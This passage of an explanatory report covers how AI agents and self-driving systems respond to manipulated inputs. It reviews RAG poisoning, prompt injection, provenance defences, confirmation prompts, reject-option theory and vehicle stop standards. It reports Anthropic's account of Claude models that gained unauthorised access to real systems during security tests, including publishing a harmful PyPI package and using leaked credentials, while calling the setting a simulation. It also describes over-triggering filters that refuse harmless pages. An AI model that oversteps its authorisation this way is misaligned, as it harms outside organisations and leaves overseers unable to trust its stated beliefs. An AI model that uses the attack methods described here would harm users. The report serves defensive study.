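The attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five pages the models read was planted, 42% when two were, and 99% when all five were. With all five planted, the three models agreed almost perfectly and were nearly always wrong. They had all read the same pages, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

Mohanty and colleagues instead recommend the approach of an earlier system, RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each page separately and the system then combines the answers. A planted page can affect only the answer drawn from it, not how the model reads the other pages. This makes it possible to prove how many planted pages the system can tolerate, but the proof does not apply if the attacker plants more than that.

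*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports some success even when planted passages heavily outnumbered the others. Average attack success was 64% to 90% without its filter and 13% to 62% with it, depending on the system protected, and accuracy rose in every case. But the test used the same published attack that Mohanty and colleagues' defence had stopped before they changed the formatting, so the filter might also do worse against an attacker who adapts.

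An attacker may need only one page. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a single document that presents the true answer as outdated, invents events that overturned it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the false answer. An agent that counts the authorities named in the text would find plenty of support, all of it from one author. The agent needs to count separate origins instead, by checking who published each page and whether some pages copied others.

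### Provenance and checks before irreversible steps

*Provenance* is a record of where information came from. If an agent's software keeps that record outside the text the model reads, a stranger can't pass a message off as a maintainer's just by writing that it is. Choi and colleagues tested several defences of this kind on the simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| Defence | Fake records succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
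|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on the trusted parts | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each action (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of every piece of data (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking follows each piece of data through everything the agent does with it and blocks actions that depend on untrusted sources. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks, because much useful work depends on what strangers write. A less strict version of CaMeL let 23.1% of the attacks through. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the record of where a value came from when a model extracted it from a longer text.

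Unpredictable labels require far fewer resources. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, resisted the fake-button attack because it gives each button a random label that an attacker can't guess. In the researchers' tests on web pages, such labels cut the attack's success rate to zero on all six models, but the attack worked 60% to 100% of the time when the attacker knew the right label. The labels also didn't stop an attacker from adding an invented payment to a list that the agent was totalling.

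A record of where a statement came from can't show that the statement is true. A seller's product description may be false even though it comes from the seller. Such records help most in establishing who said something, while independent sources help most in checking whether it is true.

Before an agent pays for something or runs a command, its software can recheck the important facts through a route that planted text can't alter. When the fake review made an agent click the purchase button, the browser software still had a correct record of which button the label belonged to. Comparing that button's real name with what the agent said it was clicking would have revealed the mismatch. Software could also refuse to accept new code unless its own log showed that the agent had opened it. Choi and colleagues didn't test either check. Asking the user to confirm hadn't stopped the attacks, because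 the user saw either too little detail or the agent's own mistaken explanation.

Golinelli and colleagues' puzzles included a trusted final check. A separate service held the real flag, so a fake one could never count as a solution, though the service couldn't stop agents from following false leads for dozens of turns. Most questions that people give to web agents have no such check. An agent can check a bank balance with the bank, but it has to rely on what strangers have written to find out whether a hotel is quiet.

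## How browsing agents respond to suspicious text

An agent often can't check a page against an independent source, but it still has to respond to what it has read. It can ignore suspicious text and carry on, tell the user, ask before a sensitive step, or refuse to use the page. Its developers can also limit in advance what it can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use several of these measures, all of which have drawbacks when the text is harmless.

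### What the developers' rules require

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible sources of instructions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and developers rank above users. Web pages, files and other tool results have no authority, so a model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page.

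Applying that rule strictly would make agents less useful, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README. OpenAI therefore told models to ignore instructions they find that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

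One of OpenAI's examples shows why ranking sources by authority isn't enough. A user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the user gave the page authority, an agent that relied only on the ranking would follow the attacker's instruction. OpenAI wants the model to notice that this is an unlikely request from an IT department and check with the user.

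OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. It also lets users override the rule about controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The new details may well be genuine, but the agent asks because a mistake would be expensive. The rule also covers false information that a filter for commands would miss, since an account number isn't a command. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

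Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on a detailed ranking, but reaches much the same position. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user wants. Claude may trust an established programming tool more than an unreliable website. The constitution also states that pausing for human confirmation is especially likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a destructive action.

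Google also puts fixed rules in the software around its model. Gavish lists rules that require user confirmation, sanitize web addresses, and restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence. When a new attack appears, engineers can change these rules through a configuration update, which is much faster than retraining a model.

### Ignoring the text and carrying on

Ignoring planted text is the most convenient response for the user when it works, because the agent finishes the task without interrupting them. But it depends on the model resisting every instruction it shouldn't follow.

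OpenAI tests how its models respond to malicious instructions using GPT-Red, an attacking model described in *GPT-Red* (2026). It trained GPT-Red through self-play to find weaknesses, partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks through direct chat. When OpenAI hid instructions in material that agents process, such as emails and web pages, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the gap between the chat and agent results is large enough that a good result in chat is weak evidence of safety on the web.

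A rule to ignore unrelated instructions also misses attacks that fit the task. In Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's current work. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, might be told to add a hidden way into the software. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily bypassed it, although its designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

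Google says that training Gemini to ignore embedded commands has reduced successful attacks without making it less efficient at routine work. Gavish gives no figures for either effect, so it's hard to judge how much useful text the model now also ignores.

### Telling the user

An agent that silently ignores an instruction protects one user but gives nobody a reason to investigate the page. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, mention the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

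The warning has to be in the reply, because few users will find the attack elsewhere. Most agent software keeps a history of the tools an agent has used, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A warning is less useful after the agent has acted, because the user may still have time to cancel a card but can't recall an email.

Warnings also become less useful when they are frequent. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found confirmed instructions to AI systems on about 1 page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that reads a million pages would encounter about eight such pages. If a detector caught all eight but also flagged 0.1% of the other pages, the user would get about 1,000 false warnings, and fewer than 1% of all warnings would be correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to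 fall to about 1 in 124,000.

The true rate is higher, and an attacker may target the sites a particular agent visits. But many of those eight instructions would be pranks or requests not to copy the site, and a user has little reason to hear about either.

### Filters that react to harmless words

Many systems put a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions. These filters can mistake harmless text for an attack. *InjecGuard*, a 2024 paper, introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts that include words common in attacks, such as "ignore". On these texts, the accuracy of leading filters of the time fell to around 60%, not much better than random guessing.

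The filters had learned to associate certain words with attacks, whatever the sentence meant. They could flag a recipe that tells cooks to ignore the previous step if they are using tinned beans. They could also flag the articles about prompt injection that made up most of the matches in a simple search that Google ran.

The result is old and filters have since improved, but newer defences still reject legitimate material. In Zhan and colleagues' 2026 tests, this made agents fail a large share of their ordinary tasks. A user who rarely meets an attack would notice those failures long before any benefit.

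How the software responds to suspicious text matters as much as how often it flags text. If it removes only the flagged sentence, a false alarm may do no harm, but if it refuses the whole page, the user loses everything on it.

### Refusals that somebody provokes

An attacker can also harm the people a filter protects by triggering it deliberately. Suppose a hotel's rival posts a review on the hotel's page and includes text that looks like a prompt injection. The agent recognises the text, refuses to use the page and books a room elsewhere. The attack relies on the filter detecting the text, so a more sensitive filter makes it easier.

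In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov studied systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. They showed that adding one document could stop a system from answering a chosen question. The system appeared to decline because it lacked the information or because an answer would be unsafe, so a user would have no reason to suspect an attack.

Any system that automatically refuses when it encounters suspicious text has the same weakness, because anyone who can write such text can decide when the system refuses. The man who trapped robotaxis with traffic cones exploited a similar rule. Someone who provokes a refusal can also easily deny having meant to. A reviewer can claim to have been joking, and the web already contains thousands of instructions that seem to be jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away.

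An agent that ignores only the suspicious passage gives an attacker less power than one that refuses the whole page, but the attacker may still be able to mix the suspicious words with facts the agent needs. The agent can then look for those facts elsewhere, and its operator can watch for sites that suddenly cause many refusals.

### Asking before a sensitive step

Asking the user keeps them in control of the important step, as long as they read the question. The 2025 Model Spec warns that requiring several confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically.

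Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Nearly all requests are harmless, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If 1 request in 10,000 came from an attack, a user who rejected only those would approve 99.99%. The 93% rate therefore doesn't establish that people click without reading, although it is often taken as evidence that they do.

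The figure that matters is how often users approve a harmful request. If the attack leaves the question to the user intact, then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{agent proposes harmful step})\times P(\text{user approves}\mid\text{harmful step}).$$

Suppose planted text makes an agent propose a harmful step 3.77% of the time, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agent asks the user for approval before acting. If users approve harmful steps as often as all others, 93% of the time, the agent still carries out a harmful step about 3.5% of the time. If they approve only 20% of harmful steps, that rate falls to about 0.75%. We can't tell from the overall approval rate which case is closer to the truth.

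A careful user can also approve a harmful step because the confirmation question is misleading, as in Choi and colleagues' attacks with fake records. A question such as "Continue with checkout?" omits the recipient and the amount, so even an attentive person can't tell from it that either is wrong. The software should show both, taking them from its own records rather than from the model's description.

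Anthropic has since added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, in which a classifier judges each action and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary use and let through 17% of actions that exceeded what the user wanted, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases. The classifier isn't subject to the fatigue that users can feel when approving many actions, but it would be less safe than a very careful user.

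Confirmation also takes time. A fare, for example, may expire while the user is asleep. Large numbers of requests can overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

### Limiting the agent in advance

If developers can't rely on an agent to recognise an attack, they can still limit what a successful attack achieves. The 2025 Model Spec calls for a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it has to ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, so the user can confirm once at the start instead of approving many small steps.

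The scope limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. An attacker could still get the agent to choose a bad hotel within the budget. A scope helps most if separate software enforces it, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may also misjudge its own limits.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates commands from data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted pages and emails but can only return a value, such as a date or an address. It can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send anything. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks that record against a set of rules before every action.

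CaMeL's designers reported that their system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. On that evidence, a protected agent fails about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. The drop was much larger in Choi and colleagues' tests, where CaMeL's strict setting more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. They used a different model and stricter rules, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how the system is set up.

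CaMeL's design is a poor fit for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the full program without reading the email. CaMeL also can't detect that a planted review is false, so the second model may pass on the review's claims without breaking any rule.

### Doubts that let the task go on

Agents in doubt can also carry on when they should stop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests, although no attacker had tried to confuse the models.

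Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret string from a target machine. The prompt described a fictional scenario and said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning.

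Anthropic tested that belief by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps, without the history that led to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough, but during the task the model interpreted it in a way that allowed it to continue. Several times, when it saw signs of the real internet, it noted that its next step would work either way.

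The researchers also reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its error and stopped attacking, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet studied it in the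 same depth.

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and regarded them as closer to operational failures. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Some of its monitoring software had the same weakness. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

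These cases are rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told to attack something, so Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger.

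Both companies have rules that address this mistake. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider the stakes if it were real. The constitution dates from January 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the written rule was evidently not enough. The new Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. The advantage of this rule is that a model doesn't have to work out whether its surroundings are real before deciding how carefully to act. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects.

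### A request to re-enter payment details

A browsing agent can face a similar temptation during an ordinary purchase. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a $300 hotel room with a stored card. After the agent submits the payment, a message says the session has expired and the card details must be entered again.

A notice that a payment session has expired may be genuine, or it may be part of a fake form that an attacker has placed on the page to collect card numbers. The wording could be identical in both cases, and neither contains a command aimed at an AI, so a filter for planted instructions would probably let both through.

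| Response | If the message is honest | If an attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the details | the agent books the room | the attacker gets the card number |
| Ignore the message | the payment may never go through | the card is safe, but nobody is warned |
| Enter the details and tell the user afterwards | the agent books the room, and the user reads a needless warning | the attacker gets the card number, but the user can cancel the card |
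| Ask first | the agent books the room if the user answers in time | the card is safe if the user spots the false form |
| Refuse the page | the hotel loses a booking | the card is safe |
| Allow the card to go only to approved addresses | the agent books the room if the hotel's payment company is on the list | the software blocks the form |

Entering the details finishes the job, and the agent can easily justify it because sessions often expire. Anthropic's incidents give reason to distrust that kind of reasoning. Refusing also carries a risk, because a rival could plant the message to make agents refuse, so that the hotel loses bookings.

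Asking the user comes closest to OpenAI's example of the changed bank details. The agent should tell the user which address would receive the card number and whether it differs from the one used for the first payment. Before asking, the agent can open the hotel's site separately and check whether the booking already exists. That would reveal some false messages and keep a customer from paying twice.

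A spending limit set in advance can reduce the loss when the user approves something too quickly. If an agent booking a $300 room has only a single-use card number capped at $300, an attacker who obtains the number can take no more than that.

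## Choosing when to stop, ask or carry on

The agent with the hotel booking and the car at a defaced stop sign both have to act without knowing whether somebody is trying to fool them. Decision theory has a simple rule for acting on an uncertain reading, based on how bad a mistake would be and how bad it would be to hold back. The rule needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error, and an attacker can corrupt that estimate.

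### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, described the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs $d$. If the machine's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, then answering costs $1-p$ on average. The machine should abstain when that is more than $d$, or in other words when

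$$p<1-d.$$

If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the machine should answer only when its best answer is more than 80% likely to be right. It doesn't need the exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

For a car on a quiet street, the penalty might be 1,000 for a wrong action and 5 for a brief stop (both numbers are invented). Dividing both by 1,000 gives $d=0.005$, so the car should carry on only when the chance of error is below 0.5%. The small classifier in the snowball experiments wasn't confident enough about any clean sign to meet that standard.

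The same penalties apply to the tampering alarm from the first section, which was right only 0.94% of the time. Suppose driving on always leads to a wrong action when the attack is real, and never does when the damage is innocent. Ignoring the alarm then carries an average penalty of 9.4, compared with 5 for stopping, so the car should stop even though the alarm is almost always false.

On a freeway the answer changes, because a stopped car is a hazard. *Study Links Poor Visibility of Stopped Cars to Collisions* (Automotive Fleet, 2021) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that crashes involving a stopped or disabled vehicle, in which visibility was a factor, killed 566 people and injured 14,371 a year in the United States between 2016 and 2018. Those figures cover all types of road and don't concern driverless cars, but they show that stopping can be dangerous. If the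 harm from stopping is set at 200 on the freeway instead of 5, the car should carry on until the chance of error reaches 20%, so it should ignore the 0.94% alarm. If stopping is as dangerous as the mistake it prevents, the car should never stop.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a general form of the rule in which the cost of abstaining, $c(x)$, depends on the input $x$. A car could use one confidence threshold for an empty side street and another for a fast lane in the rain, since a single fixed threshold can't be right for both.

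All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows, using satellite and aerial images, that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. A car using this approach would need more confidence to accept "speed limit 80" than to accept "stop", because wrongly accepting "speed limit 80" is more dangerous. But engineers would set those thresholds using ordinary errors. The thresholds may not protect against an attacker who finds a leaf position that gives a wrong answer with 97% confidence, because the car relies on that confidence to decide whether to accept the answer.

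### Guarantees that assume familiar inputs

Two common methods try to give abstention a measurable error rate. Both depend on future inputs resembling past ones.

*Selective classification* combines a classifier $h$ with a set $S$ of inputs it agrees to answer. Engineers measure two things:

$$\text{coverage}=P(x\in S),\qquad \text{selective risk}=P\big(h(x)\neq y\mid x\in S\big).$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a sign reader is given 10,000 test photographs, answers 9,000 and gets 18 of those wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% limit for the quiet street.

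The system needs a score for how doubtful each input is so that it can decide which ones to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* proves that two ways of learning this score would recover the right one with unlimited data. But the proof covers only inputs from the same source as the training data, and an attacker doesn't sample from that source. The attacker looks for one of the 18 photographs that the system answers wrongly, or something like it, and reproduces it on a real sign. The selective risk at that sign is then close to 100%, even though the system's test results haven't changed.

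*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible labels instead of one. It starts with calibration images that the model didn't train on, say 999 of them. For each one, engineers compute a score, such as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as a cut-off. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The resulting set $C(x)$ then satisfies

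$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\geq 99\%.$$

A car could act when the set contains one label and use a fallback when it contains several. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, because a poor model just produces larger sets.

However, the 99% is an average over all images, so the 1% of failures could all fall among the sets with a single label. If nine images in ten give a single label, up to 1.1% of those labels could be wrong, more than twice the limit on the quiet street.

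The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that when the new image's score is ranked with the calibration scores, it is equally likely to land in any position. Rain that was present during calibration meets this requirement, but an attacker's sign doesn't, because the attacker chose it for its effect on the model. If attackers alter 1 image in 10,000, the right label is still in the set at least 98.99% of the time across the fleet. An operator who checks that overall rate will see almost nothing wrong, even if every car that passes one junction misreads the sign there.

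### Why a separate attack detector rarely helps

Engineers might add a detector that rejects altered images before they reach the classifier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for one large class of attacks, detecting that an image has been altered isn't much easier than working out what it really shows.

Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every version of an image $x$ changed by up to $\epsilon$. It must also accept and correctly label the unaltered image, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that correctly labels every version changed by up to $\epsilon/2$.

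The classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ from the original. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search must find something, since the original image is in range and the detector accepts it. And whatever it finds has the right label, because

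$$d(x,x')\leq d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\leq \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so the image $x'$ that it found lies within the range where the detector makes no mistakes. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long to run in practice. The result is useful mainly for judging claims about detectors, because researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best in existence. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against changes of a certain size, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half as large. Most of the teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who knew about the detector.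 Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

The argument has two gaps. The first is that robust classification might be easy with unlimited computing power, and then a good detector would no longer imply a surprising breakthrough. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the shortage seems to be of data, not computing power. The second gap matters more for road signs. The proof works only for measures of distance that obey the inequality above, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't. So nobody has proved that detecting a planted leaf is as hard as reading the sign beneath it. The record of broken detectors is still a good reason to distrust a leaf detector tested only on leaves from a fixed collection.

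### What abstention can still guarantee

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied what a system can guarantee when an attacker may replace its inputs with any others. A system that judges each input separately can guarantee very little, because an attacker who finds one input that it answers wrongly can submit that input repeatedly, however well the system chooses when to abstain.

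Repetition can also reveal the attack if the system looks at many inputs together, even though each one may look normal on its own. Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, uses this. It trains a classifier in the usual way, then takes a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and looks for a rival classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. If such a rival exists, the training data can't show which of the two is right, so the algorithm abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the batch.

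With $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, the share of new inputs that Rejectron answers wrongly is at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

except with probability $\delta$. The same bound applies to false rejections, meaning unaltered inputs that the algorithm refuses to answer. Here $d$ is no longer a cost but the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the classifier could fit. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and the training data.

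The theorem needs a lot of data to give a small bound. For a rule that draws a straight boundary using nine measurements, $d=10$, and the bound is about 2% with a million training examples and a million new inputs. Reducing it to 0.5% would take about 20 million of each. Image networks can fit far more patterns, so the formula gives no useful bound for them, although an algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. The theorem also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), adds that its algorithms don't resist small changes to an input, though they may abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

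The bounds also limit provoked refusals. If an attacker alters 5% of the inputs, the share that the system rejects can rise by at most 5 percentage points, so the attacker can't use those inputs to make it reject everyone else's. This protects the average customer, but the attacker may aim the whole 5% at one hotel or one junction.

A car has seconds to decide, so it can't wait for a batch of inputs. Its operator can run this kind of check afterwards, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, for instance once a day. The check would come too late for the first car attacked, but it may protect later ones.

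### Attackers who want the stop

Chow's rule takes the chance of error as given and does not account for the possibility that someone will respond to the rule itself.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 odd-looking obstacles in a month, and 10 of them mark a real danger. At the quiet-street costs, driving through them all would cost 10,000 and stopping for them all would cost 5,000, so the fleet stops. Then an attacker who enjoys stopping cars adds 9,000 harmless obstacles that look the same. Stopping for everything would now cost 50,000. Only 1 obstacle in 1,000 is dangerous, so under Chow's rule the fleet drives through them all, at a cost of 10,000. The harmless obstacles have doubled the operator's losses and led its cars to hit all ten real dangers.

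Both fixed policies can therefore be exploited. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because it harms the people behind the real barriers. An easy way to tell the obstacles apart would help, as would a response that gives the attacker less.

Randomness can help if chance decides who gets an extra check. Say a shopping agent verifies the seller's bank details by a separate route for 20% of purchases, picked at random. A trick that works on one purchase escapes the check 80% of the time. The chance that it escapes on 20 purchases in a row is

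$$0.8^{20}\approx 1.2\%.$$

On average, four customers lose money before a check exposes the trick. Random checks are suitable when the company can refund those losses. Letting a car drive past 1 cone in 5 at random would be indefensible, because a road worker may be standing behind the cone. Tramèr also warns that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

Cars in a fleet can also share what they encounter. If six cars stop at the same corner within an hour, the operator can route others around it and send someone to look. That the cars agree is weak evidence about what is there, because they run the same software. Sharing also helps an attacker, since a single planted cone might close a street to the whole fleet. A shared warning should expire quickly unless a person or a different kind of sensor confirms it.

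### Responses between carrying on and stopping

Most real systems can do more than stop or carry on. A car can slow down, which gives its camera more time and makes any collision less severe. Meanwhile, it can compare the sign with its map. An agent can open the hotel's site in a new window, and either system can ask a person.

The table extends the quiet-street example with more invented numbers. It assumes that a mistake caught in time costs nothing further.

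| Response | Cost of responding | Mistakes prevented | Cheapest when the chance of error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | none | below 0.125% |
| Slow down and cross-check | 1 | 80% | 0.125% to 1.3% |
| Ask a person | 3 | 95% | 1.3% to 4% |
| Stop | 5 | all | above 4% |

With only two options, the car stopped whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.5%. With the middle options, it starts taking precautions at 0.125% and stops only above 4%, so it is more careful and less of an obstruction. An attacker also gains less, because the operator loses 1 instead of 5 when a planted trigger leads to a cross-check.

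Asking a person is worthwhile only if the answer comes quickly. In this example, if waiting raises the loss from asking above 4, asking never has the lowest expected loss. The car should then cross-check at up to a 2% chance of error and stop above that.

Delays can grow very fast. Suppose a support team can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receives 10. In an emergency, 80 arrive each minute. The number waiting grows by

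$$80-40=40\text{ a minute}.$$

After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 30 minutes to reach the front. If demand then drops back to 10 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 30 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by the time this limits its growth, most of the fleet is standing still.

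Doubling the team would stop the queue from growing, but the operator would be paying enough extra staff to handle 40 requests, and they would sit idle on almost all other days. Grouping similar requests is cheaper. During the San Francisco blackout, many of the questions about dark signals probably had the same answer, so one decision could have covered them. An operator can also cap the number of requests from one location, so that somebody putting out traffic cones can't occupy the whole team.

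Above all, a car needs a sensible plan for when no answer comes, such as creeping out of the junction to the kerb. In October 2026 Britain suggested that future international rules might cover how a vehicle performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### What the vehicle standards require

The standards cover how to stop in much more detail than when to stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state in which a vehicle ends a trip it can't safely continue.

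An analysis by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found that people use the term in two senses. The *attainable* condition is the best state the automated system can reach given its own limits. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the vehicle and the road, regardless of the automated system's weaknesses. A car that stops in the middle of a junction because its software can't do anything better may have reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, which is less demanding, but in places uses it in the expected sense.

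European law goes further in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires a driverless vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit from 65 mph takes about 7 seconds and 106 metres. The vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or a person, on board or remote, has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The regulation also allows graded responses, including a lower speed and remote help.

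A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) distinguishes a vehicle stopping in the traffic lane from one stopping on the shoulder and sets minimum requirements for each. It doesn't cover how a vehicle detects that it should stop, so it leaves the hardest decision, when to stop, to the manufacturer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated parking, requires a vehicle to go straight to a minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. It needn't do so if it briefly seems to have left its permitted area because of a positioning error. Stopping for any recognised misuse lets a prankster halt the car at will. That is tolerable in a car park, where speeds can't exceed 30 km/h and a stop does little harm, but the same rule would be very useful to attackers on a busy road.

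The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved worldwide rules for automated driving in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported that the rules require audited safety management and continuous monitoring of vehicles after sale. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on these processes, and on the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July started a six-month period for objections. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

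The United States takes part through a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries that sign up to this text are expected to start adopting it but can decline by giving notice. NHTSA is also revising its own voluntary guidance, and the possible chapters include work zones and remote assistance.

The UN text uses "*mitigated* risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", and the new term's meaning isn't settled. In September, Britain was still listing open questions about the definition and about what a vehicle must do after it stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to interpret the reporting rules, points out that they don't require a manufacturer to report a stop that succeeded but left the vehicle in an unsafe place. On that reading, many of the stops that blocked San Francisco's junctions would not have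 been reportable under this heading.

### A leaf between two standards

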